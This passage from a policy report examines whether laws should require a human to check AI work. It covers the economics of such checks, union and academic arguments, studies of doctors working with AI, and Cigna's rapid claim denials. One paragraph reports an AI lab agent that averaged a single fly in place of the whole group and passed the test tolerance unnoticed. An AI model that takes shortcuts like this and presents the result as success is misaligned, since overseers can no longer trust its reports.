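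The time a human check adds depends on where in the process it comes. By the same formula, adding a check after the second step raises the total only from 15.6 to about 16.7 minutes. A check after the first step takes 25 minutes by itself, which eliminates the time saving. Requiring a check at a convenient point might therefore slow a firm down very little, but a rule that ignored the order of the work could make the AI hardly worth using.

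People remain in this model because somebody checks the end of every chain. But there are fewer checks, and the firm may be able to hire a less skilled worker to do them. The model probably makes long chains look too attractive, since the final check always catches a failure and takes no longer for ten steps than for one. Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining would still save time if each extra step made the check somewhat longer. A more serious problem is that the model doesn't account for errors that get past the check and harm customers.

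Long chains of AI steps are still rare. Demirer and colleagues used records of which occupational tasks people give to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Runs of neighbouring tasks done with AI averaged only 1.45 tasks. The clustering of AI steps mentioned earlier is also modest. Each adjacent AI task is associated with a 4 to 6 percentage point higher chance that AI does a given task, after adjusting for differences between groups of occupations or types of task. This correlation doesn't show that any firm removed a person to join two steps together.

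### What an economy gives up by keeping AI as a tool

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the distinction between tools and agents to a whole economy. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In "Agent World", each AI agent can do the work of at least one person, and agents can multiply as computing gets cheaper. Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045, running the model 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as how many agents a given amount of computing power can support.

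Tool World grew by an average of 2.0% a year and Agent World by 5.8%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, 2.0% and 4.6%, it would be about 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grew faster because the agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

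Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. Sytsma also assumes that AI is safe, that it can fully substitute for human labour, and that the economy adjusts without disruption. Forecasters' published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%, according to Shenk (2026) in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*.

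The comparison is also only a rough guide to how much growth a human check would forgo. An economy could let AI agents do nearly all of the work and still have people approve the most important results, and neither of the two worlds describes that case. The model leaves out competition between firms or countries, so it can't show that those who keep people in the loop will lose to those who don't. It does suggest that partial use of AI agents forgoes most of the gain. Growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, and it accelerated dramatically where their share passed 90%.

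Sytsma also estimates that Tool World's other advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The figure depends on how strongly society dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar, given what a catastrophe could cost. A government might accept that trade-off for a whole country, but a single firm has much less reason to, because it would bear the full cost of keeping its own people in the loop and receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

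## The dispute over requiring a person: protection or empty role

If firms gain by dropping the human check, an obvious remedy is to require it by rule, as many unions and labour scholars want. Critics expect such a rule to leave an empty role. Some of them worry about workers as much as the unions do, but think the rule would help workers less than it appears to.

### The case for a rule

Supporters argue that people who do a job know things the data leave out. A nurse may see that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, and software that reads only the chart will miss it. Unions and professional associations have therefore backed what Khan calls "worker-in-command" bills, which let workers reject, modify or override the machine's output. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues more broadly that workers are best placed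 to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them turn that knowledge into protections.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example of such knowledge from a biology lab. An AI agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab averages each fly's speed and then averages across flies, but the agent used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method. The case supports keeping an expert, but an expert who merely approved the result would have missed the mistake.

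Another argument is that a firm can profit from replacing people even when the economy as a whole loses. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, explain this through "rents", the amount by which a worker's pay exceeds what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year to a technician who could earn $70,000 in another job, and a machine that does the same work costs $90,000. The firm saves $10,000 by buying the machine and the technician loses $30,000, so together they are $20,000 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at high-rent tasks. They add that the American tax code burdens firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in software to replace them.

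Employers also escape obligations when they automate. A writer for the labour-law site OnLabor calls automation "the ultimate exit strategy from the costs of employing people", since robots don't form unions or go on strike.

These arguments show that firms will sometimes automate too much, but requiring a human role would also prevent automation that brings a net gain. If the machine in the example cost $50,000, the firm would save $50,000 and the technician would still lose $30,000. The two together would gain $20,000, but the requirement would still block the change.

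Finally, a rule that applies to all competitors stops them from undercutting each other by dropping the human check. Unions have long defended minimum wages with the same argument. But a firm that can move the work to a place where the rule doesn't apply may still undercut the rest.

### The pro-worker AI programme

Acemoglu and colleagues share much of the unions' diagnosis, but they don't propose requiring a person. Their programme, which they first set out in a 2023 policy memo and updated in February 2026, aims to change which AI tools firms build and buy. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

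They illustrate this with two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained worker through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. The other suggests tests and procedures to a trained technician, who needs experience to use them. A human-in-the-loop rule would treat the two tools alike because both leave a person at the aircraft, but only the technician's tool makes expertise worth more.

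Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technology: those that create new tasks for people, make workers better at what they already do, make machines better at what machines already do, automate tasks, or let less expert people do expert work. They consider only the first kind unambiguously good for workers. By this standard, checking AI output would be a pro-worker job if it called for new expertise, but not if anybody could do it.

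Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will often be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a tool that replaces someone has to be almost flawless, while a tool that assists, such as a doctor's stethoscope, does not. This reasoning gets weaker as AI systems become more reliable, and it relies on their view that AI able to outperform people at most work is still far off.

None of the nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose makes a human role mandatory. Several rely on public money. American government insurance programmes paid for $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion the country spent on health care in 2023, so the government could use its purchasing to favour tools that support nurses and other staff. They would also tax labour and software more equally, strengthen competition among AI developers and give workers a say in how firms use AI. Their proposal to loosen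 occupational licences, so that a nurse practitioner with good AI tools could do work now reserved for doctors, conflicts with the unions' approach.

Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, objects to the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise commands a high price partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability can also make it less valuable. Universal schooling made literacy less valuable to the few who could already read, yet nobody concludes that schooling is bad for workers. Gans also complains that the nine policies have no obvious connection to a market failure. This criticism is fair for the proposal to increase AI expertise in government, but too harsh for the tax proposal, which addresses a specific bias against hiring.

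### A person to take the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the best-known criticism of mandatory oversight, Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. Green thinks the requirement can also do harm, because an agency finds it easier to adopt a faulty system when it can point to a person who is supposed to catch the errors. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they use the system.

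The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the "liability sponge", the worker who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the worker similarly protects the company that built or bought the system. For instance, a hospital might choose the software and decide how many patients each nurse must see, while the nurse who accepted a bad recommendation answers for the result.

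Passi and Singh explain why the person overseeing an AI system so often lacks control. They argue that overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, direct it, and step in soon enough to make a difference. Companies that build AI agents mostly offer ways to step in, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, because these are easier to provide than a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT, it told users "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and users could stop it at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it.

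Checking the work of AI agents can take an unreasonable amount of reading. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Anyone who read the log instead of taking the answer on trust would lose much of the time the agents had saved. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

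Supporters of a mandatory role blame these faults on weak rules. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just a reviewer's presence. Some of the American bills that Khan describes go further and would require reviewers to gather their own evidence before they decide. This would also protect more jobs, because reviewers would need more time for each case. Passi and Singh similarly argue that employers should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

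The reply to Elish is to shift the blame away from the worker. Khan mentions a proposal to protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. On its own, this protection would give nurses less reason to catch mistakes and might leave the patient with nobody to sue. Making the employer liable instead would lower the break-even error rate, so the human check would stay worth its cost for longer as AI errors become rarer.

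### When the company calls it collaboration

The role can also be a poor one even when it involves plenty of work. *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation* (Fox and Shorey, 2025) uses the term "augmentation-washing" for describing automation as a partnership that empowers workers, much as greenwashing hides environmental harm behind friendly branding. Its main example is Amazon. The New York Times obtained internal documents showing plans to automate 75% of the company's American warehouse and logistics operations, which could let it avoid hiring as many as 600,000 people by 2033. The same documents showed the company avoiding the words "automation" and "AI", and replacing "robot" with "cobot", short for "collaborative robot".

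Engineers coined "cobot" in the 1990s for machines that helped assembly workers, for example by reducing the effort of fitting a dashboard, while the worker stayed in charge. Fox and Shorey find that in many systems now sold under the name, workers watch the machines, clear jams and keep to the machines' pace. Similarly, some copywriters who lost their jobs to AI now do contract or gig work rewriting its output. They are still in the loop but on worse terms, which a count of people in the loop would not show.

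Amazon responds that its robots "amplify what our employees can do" and that automation creates jobs for technicians. Both claims could be true while total employment falls. To test the first claim, Fox and Shorey propose that employers be allowed to use the "cobot" label only for machines that measurably benefit workers, for instance by slowing the pace of work or giving them more autonomy. Fox and Shorey want unions to win job guarantees and sometimes a veto over new machines, and they don't conclude that a required human role is useless. Their position is much closer to the unions' than to that of critics who would remove the requirement.

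### When the law should take people out

One of those critics, the employment law professor Orly Lobel, argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that lawmakers hold AI to a double standard because they look at its failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. Lobel would compare AI and people on their results, how many people they can serve, how well their decisions can be explained, how easily their errors come to light, how fast they improve and who is liable. Where AI clearly does better, Lobel argues, the law should sometimes require automation and forbid people to intervene.

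Self-driving trucks are Lobel's main example. A 2023 California bill would have required a human safety operator in each one, and its supporters defended it both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel approves of the vetoes, arguing that a driver who can override the truck might make it less safe, and cites a federal estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. That figure doesn't show that automated trucks crash less, since they could make mistakes that people wouldn't.

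Lobel more usefully treats safety and job loss as separate questions. If having a driver doesn't improve safety, supporters of the rule have to defend it as a way to protect jobs and explain why it is better than the alternatives. Lobel prefers retraining, taxation and social welfare. Fox and Shorey respond to such proposals by arguing that vague promises of "upskilling" are worth little without training funds and enforceable guarantees of other work.

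Lobel's example from aviation suggests that the two sides needn't always conflict. International rules let airliners fly just 1,000 feet above one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. The pilots give up the controls under these rules, but airlines still employ them because they have other work to do on the flight. A trucker whose job is mostly driving would have much less other work left if the driving were automated.

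### How protecting a senior job can cost a junior one

A rule that preserves one person's job may eliminate someone else's. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how firms combine tasks into jobs. A job's wage reflects its most expert task, so firms waste money when an expert does simple work. But if they split the work between two people, whoever receives it must reconstruct what the other has done. Firms weigh the wasted wages against this extra work. Gans finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job and eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

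In an invented example, an insurer handles 9,000 claims a month. A junior at $30 an hour spends 60 minutes preparing each file. A senior at $90 an hour then spends 10 minutes catching up on it and 20 minutes deciding. Preparation and catching up cost $30 + $15 = $45 per file. If the senior prepared the file alone, it would cost $90, so the insurer employs juniors.

Then AI prepares the files, and someone has to spend 10 minutes checking each one. Its standard summaries also reduce the time the senior needs to catch up on a file to 5 minutes. If a junior does the check, each file costs $5 for the junior's time and $7.50 for the senior's, or $12.50 in total. If the senior does the check, no catching up is needed, but the 10 minutes cost $15, so the insurer leaves the check to juniors.

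Now suppose a law says that the senior who decides the claim must personally check the AI's work. At 150 hours a month per employee, the staff would be:

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 30 |
| With AI and no rule | 10 | 25 |
| With AI and the rule | 0 | 30 |

The rule saves five senior jobs and eliminates ten junior ones. The seniors' association could truthfully report that none of its members had lost their jobs, but the insurer would have nobody in training to replace them.

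The rule isn't always the reason juniors lose work. If the AI's summaries hadn't saved the senior any time catching up, a junior's check would have cost $20, and the insurer would have given the work to seniors even without the rule. Lawmakers can also write the rule to reserve particular tasks for people, as some bills do. That would protect the juniors if file preparation were on the list, but the insurer would then lose the saving from AI. The licensing reform that Acemoglu and colleagues propose would instead let juniors with good tools take on some of the seniors' work.

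### What would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is factual, starting with whether the person improves the result. Crootof and colleagues warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both. Research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that some combinations of people and AI did better than either alone, while others did worse. Where the pair does worse, the safety argument for requiring a person fails, leaving only the jobs argument.

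The effect of a rule also depends on what employers would do without it. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* distinguishes strong bundles, whose tasks are expensive to separate, from weak ones, whose tasks are cheap to separate. Employers may keep a strong bundle together without any law. A weak bundle needs the law, but it also gives employers the most to gain by getting around it. Acemoglu and colleagues believe that firms are neglecting pro-worker tools, but they describe this as an informal assessment, so evidence of what firms have done with their human checks would be valuable.

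Even a strong right to override AI is useless to someone who can no longer do the work. The World Economic Forum compares office workers to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot, and wants employers to provide similar practice. Supporters of a mandatory human role need this practice to keep workers skilled, and they need employers to pay for the hours it takes.

Reviewers' own work may also undermine a human-in-the-loop rule. Firms increasingly train AI on what their expert employees do, and Acemoglu and colleagues remark that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. Vincent, in *Augmentation is a data flow problem*, argues that whether AI augments or replaces people depends on who controls the data. If reviewers' corrections are enough to build a model that runs without people elsewhere, the rule may protect today's reviewers but end their occupation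 sooner.

Review requirements are also hard to enforce. American bills call for "review", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review", according to Khan. An inspector can easily confirm that a reviewer's name is on a file, but not that the reviewer thought about the case. The time spent on each case and the share of decisions that reviewers overturn are easier to measure, but a low share could mean either that the reviewers are careless or that the machine is usually right.

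## Whether the person still improves the result

A reviewer who overturns many of an AI system's decisions may not be improving the results, because some of those decisions were right. Suppose an AI system is right in 92% of cases, and its reviewer overrides 5% of the right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. The wrong overrides lower accuracy by 0.92 × 5% = 4.6 percentage points, while the corrections raise it by only 0.08 × 30% = 2.4 points. The pair is therefore right in 89.8% of cases, and the company would make fewer mistakes without the reviewer.

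This reviewer does have some judgement, since they are six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. But the AI gives 11.5 right answers for every wrong one, so the reviewer has many more chances to do harm than good. A reviewer raises accuracy only if

share of wrong answers corrected ÷ share of right answers overridden > AI's accuracy ÷ AI's error rate

With the same habits, the reviewer would improve the results of any AI system that was right less than about 86% of the time. If the AI were right in 70% of cases, the pair would reach 75.5%. If it were right in 99%, the reviewer would have to be 99 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to avoid making the results worse. So a reviewer who is as good as before can become harmful as the AI improves. Unlike the break-even error rate, this limit does not depend on wages.

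Now suppose the same person would get 80% of cases right without AI. The AI raises the person's accuracy by almost ten points, but the two together are still about two points less accurate than the AI alone. An employer deciding whether to buy the system needs to compare the pair with the person alone, while anyone who wants to keep a person in the loop for accuracy needs to compare the pair with the AI alone.

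### When a pair beats both of its members

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made both comparisons in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched 5,126 papers and found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put results as different as error rates and quality scores on one scale, they divided each difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. On this scale, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

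People with AI did better than people alone (+0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The losses came from decision tasks, in which people choose between fixed options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the pairs did better than either alone (+0.19), although with only 34 results the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Checking claims or loan applications is a decision task, so the average result counts against keeping people in the roles that lawmakers most often want to protect.

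It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both outcomes with the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
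| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for overruling an AI that can.

These experiments mostly predate chatbots, so the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, this time by 0.53. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it is weak evidence that teamwork is getting worse.

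Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone. The rest, more than nine tenths, can show that AI helps people, but not that people improve the AI's results. The researchers also checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

However, in a newer paper, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a person would probably add less to a stronger model's work.

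Chess went through this change early. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any mix of people and programs, and teams of people with ordinary computers did better than Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs using three computers won, beating grandmasters because they were better at choosing which program to trust in each position. That advantage had faded by about 2007, according to Gwern. Today's programs are so strong that a player who overrides one is much more likely to spoil a good move than to find a better one. Professional chess players still have work because audiences want to watch people play.

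### Three studies of doctors

Results from students and online volunteers may not apply to professionals, who have years of training and often have information that the software lacks. Three large or well-known studies tested doctors.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's estimate of how likely each disease was, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They counted an answer as right if it matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

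In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal references, and a randomly chosen group could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. The doctors' scores reflected the quality of their reasoning as well as the diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the design, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports how GPT-4 did alone.

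The third study, MASAI, covered nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. For a randomly chosen half of the women, an AI system first scored the mammograms for risk. Two radiologists then read each mammogram in roughly the riskiest tenth, and one read each of the others. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers each method caught.

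| | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Change in doctors' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Accuracy varied widely | More accurate than 78% of the radiologists | No better on average than without AI | About 4% more time per patient |
| Written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | 8% less time per case, which could be chance |
| Mammograms | 73.8% of cancers found, with two readers | Not measured | 80.5% of cancers found | 44.2% fewer readings |

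The most striking result came from written cases, where doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. Written cases give a language model an advantage, though, because someone has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

GPT-4 is also an old model now, and there is still little evidence on newer ones. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, standard advice from a language model raised physicians' accuracy on radiology cases by 5 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 11.8. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the evidence from realistic settings as limited and mixed.

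Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors with narrow detection tasks, such as finding tumours in images, but not with open-ended diagnosis. The chest X-ray case doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because reading X-rays also involves looking at images. The type of task may matter less than how the doctor and the AI divide the work.

### Why good advice helped so little

The radiologists did have useful information that the AI lacked. When they saw the patient's history, which the AI never used, their estimates came 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal reasoner would do with both the AI's estimate and a radiologist's. The chance of ranking a patient with the disease above one without it was 0.85 for the AI alone and 0.88 for the ideal combination, which would have beaten 86% of the radiologists. Combining the two could therefore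 have improved the result, but the radiologists didn't achieve that gain.

One reason was that they gave the AI too little weight. On a scale where 1 means using a piece of evidence fully, they gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's estimate only 0.26. Underweighting the AI wouldn't by itself have made them worse, because someone who partly follows good advice still ends up closer to the truth.

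The more harmful mistake was to treat the AI as an independent second opinion. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and thinks disease is possible. The AI then gives a 40% chance of disease, largely because of the same shadow. The radiologist counts this as new evidence and becomes more confident, although it adds little information.

As a result, the advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out on average. The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI's help. The AI system dates from 2019, but a newer one that works from the same image could lead to the same double counting.

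Other experiments found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Sánchez discusses a mammography experiment in which people reading the scans were much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Wrong advice like this is worse than none, because the person might have got the case right alone. Training may not prevent this, since wrong advice from a language model also misled doctors who had taken an AI literacy course.

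Automation bias is hard to spot in average accuracy. Suppose the reviewer in the first example starts approving half of the cases unread. They now correct only 15% of the AI's mistakes, but they also spoil only 2.5% of its right answers, so the pair's accuracy rises from 89.8% to 90.9%. It would reach 92% if the reviewer approved everything. An employer who looked only at accuracy would think the reviewer was improving as they read fewer cases.

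Anchoring is a related problem, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment on creative work by Chen and Chan, who compared using a language model as a "ghostwriter", which produced most of the content, and as a "sounding board", which commented on what the person had written. Comments helped non-experts get closer to the quality of experts, but experts did worse with a ghostwriter because its draft anchored them. This matters for jobs like those of Allianz's claims professionals, who start from a summary written by an AI agent.

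The fault may lie partly with how developers build AI. Kulveit and colleagues complain that benchmarks nearly always test AI systems alone, which rewards developers for replacing people rather than helping them. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues showing that a more accurate system can make a team of a person and an AI perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will fail. They want developers to test systems together with people before release. Such tests could lead to AI that is easier to work with, but they would also show employers more clearly where the person adds nothing.

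### Dividing the cases

If people combine their own judgement with an AI's so badly, it may be better to have each decide different cases. Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should decide each case if a hospital wants to limit both misdiagnoses and the cost of radiologists' time. The radiologists did better than the AI on X-rays where the AI's estimate was uncertain, so the best arrangement is for a radiologist to decide those and the AI to decide the rest. Showing a radiologist the AI's estimate is rarely worthwhile.

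For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the cases, but their share levels off at about 51%. This resembles the claims office that let AI settle half its claims without review and kept 20 of its 40 staff. Patients would get better diagnoses than from radiologists alone, and the hospital would save about half of what it spends on radiologists' time for these readings.

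Radiologists who used the AI's estimates correctly would keep more of the work. If a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, involving them would be worthwhile in 79% of cases. Learning to use AI well might therefore protect jobs better than requiring a person in every decision, though nobody has shown that radiologists can learn to do it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. But the experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. Only three of the more than one hundred experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis had assigned the parts in advance.

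MASAI also divided the work, but a radiologist still read every woman's images. The AI determined whether there would be a second reader and marked suspicious spots on the riskier images. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start but were told to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves, which would have limited anchoring. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, without significantly more false alarms. Slightly fewer women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), although that difference could be due to chance.

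The number of readings fell from 109,692 to 61,248, or from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would need 12 years to do this work instead of 22. This is the clearest evidence so far that a health service can keep a person in every decision, get better results and still need far less human work. Hernström and colleagues report a shortage of radiologists in many countries, which may still protect radiologists' jobs.

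MASAI shows that AI can replace most second readers, but it can't show that the first reader is still needed, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI system, working without a specialist, checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and 90.7% of those who didn't. These results met the targets agreed with the American regulator, but the trial didn't test whether a specialist would have caught more.

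### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer in the first example spoils 46 right answers and corrects 24 wrong ones. If each spoiled answer costs the company $50 by delaying a customer's payment, and each corrected one saves $500, the reviewer costs the company $2,300 and saves it $12,000. A person who lowers accuracy can therefore still save the company more than their wages if they catch the expensive mistakes.

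Experiments are especially bad at measuring rare disasters. If an AI system makes a catastrophic mistake once in 100,000 cases, a test with 324 patients has about a 0.3% chance of including one. Even the AI group in MASAI, with 53,043 women, would more likely than not include none. These studies therefore neither support nor refute the case for keeping a human in the loop mainly to prevent catastrophes. Human review may also fail to catch such a mistake, because a reviewer who has approved 99,999 good answers in a row may not be alert for the next one.

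In MASAI, a biopsy could usually settle whether a woman had cancer. Agarwal and colleagues had no such test for most lung conditions, so they relied on five specialists. When they defined the right answer in other ways, up to 11% of cases came out differently, although their main findings held. Many decisions at work lack even this kind of right answer. Two experienced managers may disagree about whether an employee deserves a promotion, or whether to make a goodwill gesture to a customer with a weak claim. If a person overrides the AI in such a case, it makes little sense to score the override as an error.

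The studies also provide little evidence about the effects of responsibility. The radiologists in the experiment were reading old X-rays, and no patient could sue them. Doctors who are liable for their decisions might check the AI more carefully, or they might follow it more closely because that is easier to defend in court. A hospital may also want a named doctor to explain a diagnosis to the patient, even if the doctor adds nothing to its accuracy.

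These experiments also don't measure employment. They count minutes and readings, mostly over a few hours or weeks, while hospitals decide over years how many radiologists to train and hire. Even a well-run trial with sixteen radiologists can't show whether hospitals will use the time saved for other scans or leave posts empty.

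## What has happened to human checks under cost pressure

Company records and public statements sometimes show what employers do with a human check once it costs them money, which experiments can't. An employer can remove the check, shorten it or limit it to selected cases, and some have restored a check after things went wrong. Shortening a check and limiting it can eliminate the same number of jobs but affect customers very differently. The claims office could cut nine tenths of its reviewers by reducing each review from five minutes to thirty seconds, or by reviewing only one claim in ten. A person would still approve every claim under the first plan, but only the second would give reviewers enough time to find a mistake.

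### Health insurance claims

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented case of a very short human check that rules required. In many states, an insurer's own doctor must review a claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2023 that a nurse would typically screen such a claim and pass it to a doctor known as a medical director. Former executives said processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so paying for them without a review was cheaper for Cigna.

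More than a decade ago, Cigna introduced a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") that compares each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. If the two don't match, the system marks the claim for denial and a medical director signs off. PxDx is much simpler than modern AI, but it puts the doctor in the same position as someone who approves an AI system's decisions. According to internal records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said they could "click and submit" 50 claims in about ten seconds.

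Signing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, or a third of one doctor's working time over two months. Cigna's internal dashboards allowed four minutes for a decision on whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. At four minutes each, the same denials would have kept about 67 doctors busy for those two months. Some medical directors told a colleague that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. Alan Muney, who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Doctors still signed the denials under the rule, but this created almost no work for them.

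Cigna had paid many such claims without review before PxDx, so it would be wrong to count those 67 jobs as eliminated by the system. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nervous system test to the list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. An ordinary review would have cost more than that. Requiring a doctor's review had indirectly protected patients by making small denials too expensive, until PxDx cut the review to about a second.

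Cigna also had little to lose from a wrong denial. Patients received the bills, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer found the test justified, seven months after he had it. This fits the argument by Catalini and colleagues that firms underinvest in checking when others bear most of the harm.

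It is unclear how many of the denials were wrong. According to a congressional letter described by ProPublica, patients who appealed a different kind of denial, the refusal to approve treatment in advance, won about 80% of the time. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be much lower.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had designed the system to speed up payment. It added that its reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors could approve a denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its formal answer to the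 lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

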